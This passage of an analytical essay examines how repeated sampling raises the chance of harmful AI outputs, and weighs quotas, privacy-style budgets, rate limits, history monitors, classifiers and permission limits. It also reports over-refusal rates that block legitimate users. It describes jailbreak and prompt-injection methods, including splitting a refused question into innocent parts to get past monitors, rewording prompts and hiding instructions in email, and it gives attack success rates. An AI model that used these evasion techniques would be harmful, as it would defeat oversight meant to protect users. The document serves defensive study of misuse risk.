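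The guarantee still holds, but it compares the capped system with a base model that the same user calls just as often. With a cap of one, the system matches that base model exactly, so selection inside the call adds no risk. The user still has a 98% chance of finding the harmful output in 40,000 calls, the same chance as with the base model.

Combining replies breaks the assumption in a way that affects the result. The file-listing function, the encryption function and the ransom note may each have a cost of zero, so their sum is zero, but the finished ransomware is dangerous. Only the much weaker limit for the whole record then applies. Several people can also pool their replies, so restricting each account separately would not be enough. Vijayavallabh concludes that a deployer who cannot trust its scoring system would have to apply the limit of 38 queries to every group of users who might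 share results. For a public service, this could mean 38 queries in total.

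## The case for limits that follow the user across calls

If risk depends on the total number of samples drawn, a deployer could limit that total instead of the number in each call. The limit would apply to N, the number of samples that one actor draws for one purpose across all calls. The bound on harm would be the same whether the user made a few large calls or many small ones.

This view is partly a reconstruction. Researchers have built monitors that check a user's whole history, and providers suspend accounts after repeated violations, but these systems respond to suspicious requests and do not count how many samples a user draws.

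### A ledger of draws

To enforce such a limit, the deployer would keep a running total of samples for each actor and purpose. Every call adds all n of its samples to the total, including the rejected candidates that the user never sees. The service refuses any call that would take the total over the quota.

To set the quota, we first choose the highest chance of a harmful output that we will accept, say 1%. The formula for a single capped call also works for the total, so we need

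1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ 0.01, which gives N ≤ log 0.99 / log(1 − p)

With p at 1 in 10,000, the answer is 100.5, so the quota is 100 draws, or 25 calls with a cap of four. The simpler upper bound, Np, also gives a quota of 100, and it covers any mix of prompts as long as none has a base rate above 1 in 10,000.

An ordinary-looking quota of 1,000 calls a day allows 4,000 draws, which gives a 33% chance of a harmful output every day. A program could use up that quota in 15 seconds at 4,000 requests a minute, the lowest of Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5.

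It also matters whether the quota renews. The table shows the chance that a user who spends the whole allowance gets at least one harmful output:

| Quota, with four draws per call | After one day | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 calls in total | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25 calls every 30 days | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| 25 calls a day | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 1,000 calls a day | 33% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

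A quota of 25 calls would make most services useless if it covered everything a person does. It is more reasonable as a limit on attempts at one task, since few people need more than 25 versions of a wedding toast. But the deployer then has to decide which calls serve the same purpose, and an attacker can reword a request to make it look new. If the ledger misses half of the related draws, the true total is 200 and the chance of harm is 2%.

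A ledger could avoid sorting calls by purpose if it added up the estimated risk of each draw and stopped the user when the total reached 1%. A prompt with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach that limit in ten draws, while one with a base rate of 1 in 10 million would allow 100,000. But the rates are hard to estimate. T clean test samples support a base rate of about 3/T, so the deployer would need 30 million clean samples to justify the rate of 1 in 10 million.

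The 1% limit also applies to each actor separately, so if 1,000 attackers each used their 100 draws, about ten would succeed.

### The precedent of privacy budgets

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for statistical questions about confidential data, is a well-developed example of a budget that carries over from one query to the next. An analyst who asks how many patients in a database have diabetes, and then how many other than Mr. Jones have it, can combine the two answers to learn whether Mr. Jones does, though neither answer reveals this alone.

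The remedy is to add random noise to every answer. A procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record can make any set of possible answers at most e^ε times as likely. This limits a density ratio, as the factor of n does for a capped call. A smaller ε requires more noise and gives more privacy.

According to the theorem of sequential composition, the ε values of successive answers add up. If an analyst asks k questions with privacy losses ε₁ to ε_k, all the answers together are differentially private with a loss of

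ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

This is true even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. A data owner can therefore set a total budget of 1, count 0.1 against it for each question, and stop after ten. One person's record can then change the probability of any set of ten answers by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

The theorem covers all the answers that someone sees, whoever asked for them. If three analysts each have a budget of 1 and share their answers, the total loss can reach 3, and the factor rises to about 20. Separate budgets give the promised protection only if the analysts do not share answers. An owner who cannot rely on that has to count every analyst's questions against one budget for the whole database.

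A ledger of draws works the same way, but how it counts them depends on the kind of harm. For a harmful output contained in one reply, the draws add up, and the quota in our example is 25 calls. For harm pieced together from several replies, the factors by which each call can raise the probability multiply, as they do in differential privacy. Suppose a particular combination of replies would turn up once in 10,000 tries without selection. With a cap of four, three calls can make it up to 64 times as likely, which still leaves its probability below 1%. A fourth call raises the factor to 256 and the maximum probability to 2.6%, so the quota would be three calls.

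Data owners have two advantages over AI deployers. They choose the amount of noise, so they know how much privacy each answer loses, while a deployer has to estimate p. They can also accept a small chance that the guarantee fails, in which case, by later theorems, the privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. Deployers get no similar slower growth from independent draws, because the chance of at least one success in N draws is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is nearly Np when Np is small.

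If an analyst repeats a question, the owner can resend the stored answer, which reveals nothing new. A deployer could likewise store its reply to a prompt and return it whenever the same user repeats that prompt, so that repetition produced no new samples. But a user could get a new sample by changing one word, and people who press "regenerate" want a different answer.

### Rate limits, prices and identity checks

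A rate limit is a quota that renews, so it slows a search without limiting the total number of draws. At four draws per call, a searcher making 25 calls a day needs 69 days for an even chance of a harmful output, while one making 1,000 calls a day needs less than two. The delay helps if the deployer uses it to notice the search, close the account or fix the weakness.

Charging for each draw limits an attacker to as many draws as they can afford. If each draw costs one cent, finding an output with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 costs $100 on average, so the search is worthwhile if the attacker values the output at more than $100. To deter someone who expects to gain $1,000 from it, the deployer would have to charge more than ten cents a draw. An honest customer making 1,000 calls a day, with four draws per call, would then pay more than $400 a day. The deployer could charge the higher price only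 after the first 25 related calls, but that requires the same record of past calls as a quota. Prices also don't deter an attacker who uses a stolen account, because someone else pays. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse of the company's models involved credentials stolen from business customers.

Identity checks limit how many separate sample allowances one person can get by opening new accounts, but not the size of each allowance. They also don't stop people from using other providers or running models themselves. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a physical government ID, and sometimes a live selfie, before they can use certain capabilities. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies.

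An identity check can also let a deployer apply different rules to different people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue, which gives approved security teams more help with work that attackers could also use. In tests, the program raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a security flaw is real. The deployer can therefore keep strict limits for strangers without denying help to defenders.

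### Monitoring a user's history

Stateful monitoring checks a request together with earlier ones, for example to detect whether someone keeps rewording a request that the model has refused. It can stop them early without setting a quota for everyone else.

Suppose an attacker draws one sample per call, and each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A monitor flags only 1% of the attempts, but the deployer closes the account at the first flag. Flags are about 100 times as common as harmful outputs, so the attacker has only about a 1% chance of getting a harmful output before the account is closed. A quota of 100 draws would give about the same protection.

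The calculation assumes that the monitor has an independent 1% chance of recognizing each attempt. But an attacker who finds wording that the monitor always misses can use it indefinitely. False alarms add up too. If the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary call in 1,000, a customer who makes 1,000 calls a day has a 63% chance of losing the account on the first day.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a history of requests can reveal misuse that is not apparent from any single request. One example it gives is a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

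Their method, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, starts with an existing test of dangerous knowledge and uses GPT-4.1 to make the questions harder and more harmful. The researchers kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained version of Claude refused to give it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. The team also made 15 on cybersecurity.

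The simulated attacker used a weak model to split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent the parts to a strong model, and had the weak model work out the answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused most of them. The best version of the splitting attack got 50.6% right, compared with about 30% when the weak model did every step itself.

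The defender had to tell whether a prompt was part of one of these refused questions or part of a similar question that models normally answer. Brown and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reached 0.60 on single prompts, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack.

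The researchers then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. For each user, the system stored up to 30 of the prompts that looked most suspicious individually, and a model checked them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger model, Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. The benefit of a history therefore depended heavily on the model used to check it.

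Storing the most suspicious prompts worked better than storing the latest ones. An attacker can push a harmful prompt out of a list of recent requests by sending enough harmless ones. It is harder to remove a prompt from a list ranked by suspicion.

When 1 in 100 prompts was harmful and the threshold was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, 87% of the history monitor's flags were wrong, compared with 98.5% for the single-prompt check. When 1 in 4,000 was harmful, the history monitor did about as well as before, with 83% of its flags wrong, while almost every flag from the single-prompt check was wrong. The comparison probably overstates the history monitor's advantage, because it seems to count flagged users for that monitor and flagged prompts for the single-prompt check. With so many false alarms, a deployer could not reasonably ban everyone the history monitor flagged.

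Later work supports looking beyond a single conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups related requests from different sessions. People trying to jailbreak the model tended to reuse variants of the same attack, so the monitor flagged them more often as related requests accumulated. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off.

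A monitor can correctly flag an attack too late to stop it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that drafts a password-stealing email at message 14 of a conversation, commits to sending it at message 25 and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would come after the theft. The benchmark counts a flag as timely only if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the goal. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions distinguished split-up attacks from harmless conversations well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 monitor setups were poor at flagging attacks within that window. A monitor may therefore let the decisive draw through, whereas a quota stops the user after a known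 number of draws.

### What providers do to accounts

The main AI companies already enforce some limits on whole accounts. With GPT-5, OpenAI began sorting requests by risk. An organization whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. In our example, a user making 1,000 calls a day could make 28,000 draws in seven days, enough for a 94% chance of a harmful output if OpenAI's other checks did not block the replies.

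OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar rules for cybersecurity models. The company may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the developer sends a "safety identifier" for each person who uses the app, OpenAI can suspend a single end user after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organization. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them.

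Some measures are milder than suspension. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy that the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break its rules. The company removes these filters after a period with few or no violations. Such measures lower the base rate for a suspicious user but let the user keep sampling, so a wrong flag does less damage than a suspension would.

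When GPT-5.6 was new, OpenAI also told users on its page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that many risky requests in a short time could trigger extra checks on every request from their account, on any subject. A later version of the page omits that wording, so it is unclear whether the practice continues.

OpenAI's reasoning about biological weapons resembles the argument for limits that follow a user across calls. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, the company worries less about one reply getting past a single safeguard, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help at several steps. OpenAI therefore relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow such people down. This argument is much weaker for harms that need only one successful reply.

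### Costs to legitimate users

Software developers are among the first people a strict quota would stop. A programmer who runs a script overnight to get code that passes every test may draw hundreds of samples for one purpose, which looks the same in a ledger as an attacker's search. A business that serves 10,000 customers through one account would use up a quota of 100 samples almost immediately, unless it passed on an identifier for each customer.

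Safety testers need even more draws. Brown and colleagues allowed each attack 12 calls per question and ran it up to five times, or up to 3,000 calls for 50 questions. To show that a prompt's base rate is low enough for a quota of 100 draws, a deployer needs 30,000 clean samples, 300 times the quota. Deployers could exempt verified testers, but that would make stolen tester accounts especially valuable. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes attackers who take over trusted accounts.

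Monitoring also affects honest users. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in nine succeeded. These figures do not give an overall error rate, because most banned users did not appeal and the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions.

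Limits across calls also require the deployer to keep records. A simple count needs only an account number and a total. Both OpenAI and Anthropic advise developers to hash user IDs, which replaces each name with a code. But a ledger for each purpose, or a monitor that compares requests, needs information about what people asked. If the service deletes its records after 30 days, a lifetime quota becomes a monthly one, and the chance of a harmful output over a year rises from 1% to 12%.

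Anthropic began keeping logs for 30 days with Claude Fable 5 to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept because they have legal duties about who may see privileged documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Under Anthropic's system, flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them, so stopping a repeated search may depend on how quickly the customer's staff respond.

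## The case for making every output safe however often the model is asked

Quotas and identity checks do not stop attackers who have no account with the company that runs the model. Such an attacker can hide instructions in an email and send it to 1,000 people whose AI agents summarize their inboxes, getting one attempt at each agent. If agents follow such instructions one time in 1,000, the attacker will take over one agent on average.

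The fourth view is that a deployer who cannot control N, the total number of draws, should lower p, the chance that any one draw is harmful. This view is also partly a reconstruction, because developers publish a lot about making harmful outputs rarer, but the target below comes from the arithmetic of repeated draws rather than from their policies.

### How low the base rate must be

Let δ be the highest total risk that the deployer will accept. The chance of at least one harmful output in N draws is at most Np, so it stays within δ if

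p ≤ δ/N

For a total risk of 1%, p can be at most one in a million over 10,000 draws, and one in 100 million over a million draws. Our running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000 is 100 times too high for 10,000 draws. If the 1% is the total for 1,000 attackers who each make 10,000 draws, p can be at most one in a billion.

Showing that a model meets the target takes a lot of testing. If T samples are all clean, a deployer can be 95% confident that the base rate of harmful outputs is below about 3/T, because at that rate all T would be clean only about 5% of the time (e^(−3)). The deployer therefore needs about three million clean samples to support a rate below one in a million, and 300 million for one in 100 million. At 4,000 requests a minute, the first test takes 12.5 hours and the second 52 days. If one sample in the first test is harmful, the deployer needs about 4.7 million samples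 instead of three million.

Someone also has to judge the samples. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 would leave people about 3,000 of the three million samples to check. A grader that misses half of the harmful outputs doubles the number of samples needed. All this work covers only one prompt, and an attacker can choose a prompt that nobody tested. This workload is one reason researchers try to forecast rare failures from smaller tests.

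### Ranking for safety inside the call

A deployer can reduce harm by ranking the samples within each call for safety and returning only the safest. Suppose each sample has a probability p = 1% of being harmful, the system draws n = 4 independent samples, and its safety score is perfect. A call then returns a harmful result only if all four samples are harmful, which has a probability of p^n = 0.01^4, or 1 in 100 million. A million such calls would carry a total risk of about 1%, the same as a single call without the ranking.

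Real scores make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the harmful outputs always fool the score, such as programs with a well-hidden back door. These make up 1 in 10,000 of all draws, and their effect depends on where the score ranks them. They may look like ordinary harmless outputs, in which case the system picks among all of these at random. Or the features that fool the score may also earn high marks and put the bad outputs first. The table shows the expected number of harmful results per million calls:

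| Samples per call (n) | Perfect score | 1% of harmful outputs look ordinary | 1% of harmful outputs rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 199 | 298 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 101 | 400 |
| 16 | almost 0 | 101 | 1,599 |
| 64 | almost 0 | 101 | 6,380 |

In the third column, the risk stops falling at about 1 in 10,000 because extra draws don't improve the score's ability to detect deceptive outputs. At that risk per call, 99 calls use up a total risk allowance of 1%. In the last column, extra draws make a deceptive output more likely to be selected, and the risk is back to about 1% at n = 100.

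A lower cap is therefore not always safer. Cutting it from four to one would raise the risk about 100-fold in the third column and 25-fold in the last. A deployer with the kind of score in the last column would do best with a cap of two.

Ranking helps much less against a successful jailbreak, which affects all the drafts. If nine in ten drafts are harmful, even ranking by a perfect score returns a harmful one in 66% of calls with n = 4, because all four are harmful in those calls. The system needs to be able to return none of them.

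### Output classifiers

An output classifier checks each draft and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the classifier misses a share f of harmful outputs, the base rate falls from p to fp. To cut the base rate from 1% to one in a million, the classifier can miss only one harmful output in 10,000. The miss rate may be higher under attack than on ordinary examples, because attackers look for the outputs that get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers reached the top of a test of harmful cybersecurity examples, but Anthropic still does not expect them to be perfectly robust.

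Deployers use several checks. If two classifiers each miss 1 in 100 harmful outputs and their misses are independent, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. The deployer can support each miss rate with about 300 harmful test cases, if the classifier catches them all, instead of millions of samples. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because wording that gets past one classifier may well get past the other.

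*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines classifiers with probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Human testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that could consistently extract highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, an attacker who needs only one of those answers could succeed without a universal jailbreak. The system also added less than a fortieth as much computation as a simpler design did, which matters for a check that has to run on every exchange.

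Training the model to refuse adds another layer of protection. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later monitoring still have to catch the other 8.5%.

One working safeguard can hide a fault in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused requests in a biology test about evading screening when its classifiers were switched off. With the full safeguards on, every variant refused the task, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

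### The same answer to the same request

A deployer that stores its replies could send the same one to everyone who sends the same prompt. It could also compute the "random" choices from the prompt itself, using arithmetic that does not depend on the batch, as Thinking Machines did. Ten thousand identical requests would then produce one draw. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a harmful output would stay at 0.01% instead of rising to 63%. Testing a particular prompt would take one sample, because everyone would get that answer.

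Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, an attacker can get new answers by rewording it. If ten words in a prompt each have one good synonym, a program can write 2^10, or 1,024, versions. Twenty such words give over a million. The attacker can then search among these versions instead of sampling one prompt repeatedly.

The deployer could ignore differences in capitals and spacing, or reuse an answer whenever two prompts mean nearly the same thing. Looser matching stops more attempts to get a new answer by rewording a prompt, but it also reuses more answers by mistake. For example, two invoices that differ by one digit may need different payments.

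Repeatable answers also make successful attacks easier to share. A prompt that worked once works for everyone until the deployer notices and blocks it, whereas under ordinary sampling it may fail for the next person.

### Limits on what an output can do

An agent usually has to act before it can do harm, and a deployer can restrict its actions without improving the model. Suppose the software around the invoice agent accepts payments only to accounts the company has already approved. A fraudster's hidden instruction might get into every draft, but the money couldn't reach the fraudster's account. The risk of this harm then depends on whether the software enforces the rule and whether the list of accounts is right, and no longer on p or N.

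An agent that summarizes email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them, and a coding agent may need access to only one folder. These restrictions work best when the deployer knows in advance what the task requires. They don't prevent every mistake within the task, so the invoice agent could still pay an approved supplier twice.

For committed actions that need judgement, the system can ask a person to approve them first. If the reviewer misses 1 in 100 harmful actions, approval lowers the risk 100-fold. But an attacker who can trigger many requests also gets many chances to get past the reviewer, and a reviewer who approves 200 routine actions a day may stop reading them.

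Software can do some of this checking. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, combines probes that inspect incoming content with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Permission limits protect much less against harmful information than against harmful actions. Once someone has read instructions for making a weapon, the deployer cannot take them back, so the probability p that a single output is harmful has to be low itself.

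### Published results by number of attempts

The most detailed public figures are for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent will read, as in the email example. In a comparison from about June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. It found no published prompt-injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

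The table gives results for three Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from another VentureBeat article, and those for Fable 5.1 from its system card. In the computer-use tests, the agent operates the computer through its screen, as a person would.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
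|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10; 63% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, no injection probes | 0.1% | 0.7% at 10; 1.0% at 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger attacker, no probes | 56.9% | 38 of 40 scenarios at 200 |
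| Fable 5.1 | The same, with probes | 12.8% | 36 of 40 scenarios at 200 |
| Fable 5.1 | Computer use, with or without probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios at 200 |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser use, no added safeguards | 2.6% | 10 of 110 scenarios at 10 |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser use, with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 scenarios at 10 |

The tests and attackers differ, so the rows don't measure progress on one scale. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 did far better than models from other companies. The strongest of those, Gemini 3.7 Flash, let an attack through within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most let one through between 24% and 53% of the time.

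Fable 5.1's figure of 1.0% means that it stayed within a 1% limit on total risk over about 15 attempts. Five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. To stay within the same limit over 10,000 attempts, the success rate would have to be about 700 times lower.

The coding results show that even a large reduction in p can achieve little when p starts high. Probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters but fully protected only two more of the 40 scenarios. The test was deliberately harsh, because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on their target this way and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

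In the coding test, a classifier meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse left users more exposed to prompt injection. When it blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5.1. In the test without probes, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to one.

Test results with zero successful attacks need careful interpretation. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. In September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, a newer model. The zero for browser use with auto mode comes from 1,100 attempts. Even if these were independent, they would support only a success rate below about 0.27%. At that rate, the total risk would stay within 1% for only three attempts. Also, these attacks had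 worked on the older Opus 4.7 but were not adapted to the new safeguards.

Gray Swan's benchmark covers stolen private data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments. It does not cover users who want harmful information for themselves. Anthropic has other tests for such users, including one in which an automated attacker gets 400 calls to complete tasks such as building ransomware. The attacker sees which requests the safeguards block and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as resistant to this attacker as Fable 5.

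In a separate test, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, but did not get a complete working exploit from the model alone. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as security fixes and small utilities. In four of them, they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. But the fourth view still has a limit, because a deployer can make harmful outputs extremely rare and still supply harmless parts that someone else combines into something harmful.

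Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the risk of catastrophe from biological and chemical weapons as "low but still not negligible" with the company's classifiers, access controls, bug bounty and other protections in place.

### The cost of blocking harmless requests

A model that refused every request would have a base rate of zero for harmful outputs, but nobody would use it. The closer a deployer pushes that rate toward zero, the more harmless requests it is likely to block. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a customer making 1,000 calls a day would see about one refusal every two days.

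Broader safeguards interrupt people more often. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Opus 4.8 then answered instead, which is better for the user than a refusal, but Opus 4.8 is a weaker model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the technology blogger paddo noted that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo attributed the gap to cybersecurity checks that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

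Models also differ in how readily they refuse before any classifier intervenes. Anthropic gave several models 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones in Claude Code, running each request ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious requests, compared with 83.6% for Opus 5, but it failed on 3.1% of the permitted ones, about ten times as often as Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 refused nearly as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 (90.3%) and failed on permitted ones at about half the rate (1.6%).

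Security professionals bear much of the burden because they often ask the same questions as attackers. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but its safeguards block the same work on compiled programs. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to do that work. It offers vetted organizations Mythos, a version with looser safeguards, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the 5.2 models.

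## How fast repeated attempts raise the chance of a harmful output

The formula for repeated draws, 1 − (1 − p)^N, applies to a single prompt, but safety testers usually make N attempts at each of many harmful requests. They report *success at N*, the share of requests for which at least one attempt gets a harmful answer. This share usually grows more slowly with N than it would under the single-prompt formula, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others.

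### Why growth slows down

Take five harmful requests with base rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Their average is about 2.2%. The table compares them with five requests that all have this average rate:

| Attempts per request | Success at N, equal rates | Success at N, different rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 15% |
| 100 | 89% | 35% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 55% |
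| 10,000 | almost 100% | 75% |

In the last column, each further tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 percentage points, or roughly one more request out of five. The easiest request usually produces a harmful output within the first 20 attempts. More attempts at it don't raise the score, so further growth depends on the harder requests.

After N attempts, the requests that have not yet produced a harmful output are mostly those with base rates below about 1/N. If the share of requests with a base rate below x shrinks in proportion to x^α as x gets smaller, the share without a harmful output follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to N^(−α). Every tenfold increase in attempts then multiplies this share by 10^(−α). For a single request with base rate p, by contrast, every extra attempt multiplies the chance of no harmful output by 1 − p.

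The slowdown appears only in the average across requests. For someone who wants one particular answer, a single base rate applies and the chance of success follows the ordinary formula. Someone who would accept any of the five answers has a much better chance than the average suggests. Ten attempts at each request give them a 69% chance of at least one harmful answer, although success at 10 is only 15%.

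*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success against that year's leading models rose steadily over thousands of attempts, roughly as a power law, and reached 89% for GPT-4o at 10,000. Repeated attempts also had diminishing returns in the prompt-injection results that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 4.5, where the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

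The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran a smaller test of prompt-injection attacks on agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). On five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to holding a user's files to ransom, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance per attempt, 25 independent attempts would almost never all fail, and the average would have been close to 100%. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others, as the results for individual tasks confirm.

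As long as harmful outputs are rare for every request, the chance of getting at least one rises in proportion to the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's newer prompt-injection benchmark, for example, the success rates against Claude Fable 5.1 within 10 and 15 attempts were almost exactly 10 and 15 times the single-attempt rate. Few of the easy cases have been broken yet, so each new attempt adds as much risk as the first. Newer models have lower success rates at every number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that success within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

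### The Beta law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a formula. They assume that base rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers set its shape. A smaller α means more requests with base rates close to zero, and a larger β means fewer requests with high ones. For large N,

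success at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6).

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α = 0.4 and β = 4, which makes the factor in square brackets about 1.69. The chance of success is then about 9% at one attempt, 74% at 100 and 89% at 1,000. The 9% figure is the average base rate, α/(α+β), used here because the formula does not work for very small N and gives a negative number at N = 1. At N = 100, the formula is within half a percentage point of the exact value.

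Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the requests that had not yet succeeded (10^(−0.4) = 0.398). Reaching 95% success takes around 6,600 attempts per request, and reaching 99% takes around 370,000. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows more slowly when α is smaller. With α = 0.1, a tenfold increase would leave 79% of the unsuccessful requests. This contradicts their remark at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small.

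How much a lower cap reduces risk depends on where the model is on the curve. Suppose a user makes 250 calls for each request and sees every sample. In the simulated example, a cap of four allows 1,000 draws and gives 89% success, while a cap of one allows 250 draws and gives about 82%. The lower cap removes three-quarters of the draws but prevents only a small part of the harm, because the easy requests had already succeeded long before. For a model on the early, straight part of the curve, the same change would cut the risk to about a quarter, as long as the user did not respond by making more calls.

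Feng and colleagues tested their law on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automatic judges. They made 100 attempts at each request, estimated α, and extended the curve from the success they had measured at 100:

predicted success at N = 1 − (1 − success at 100) · (100/N)^α

At N = 1,000, the 12 predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. This figure appears in the preprint's abstract and matches the errors listed in its results, although the introduction gives 1.25. The largest error was about six points, where the law predicted 82.5% and the measured figure was 88.6%. Nine of the predictions were too low, which is more dangerous for a deployer than too high, but most of them were only slightly low.

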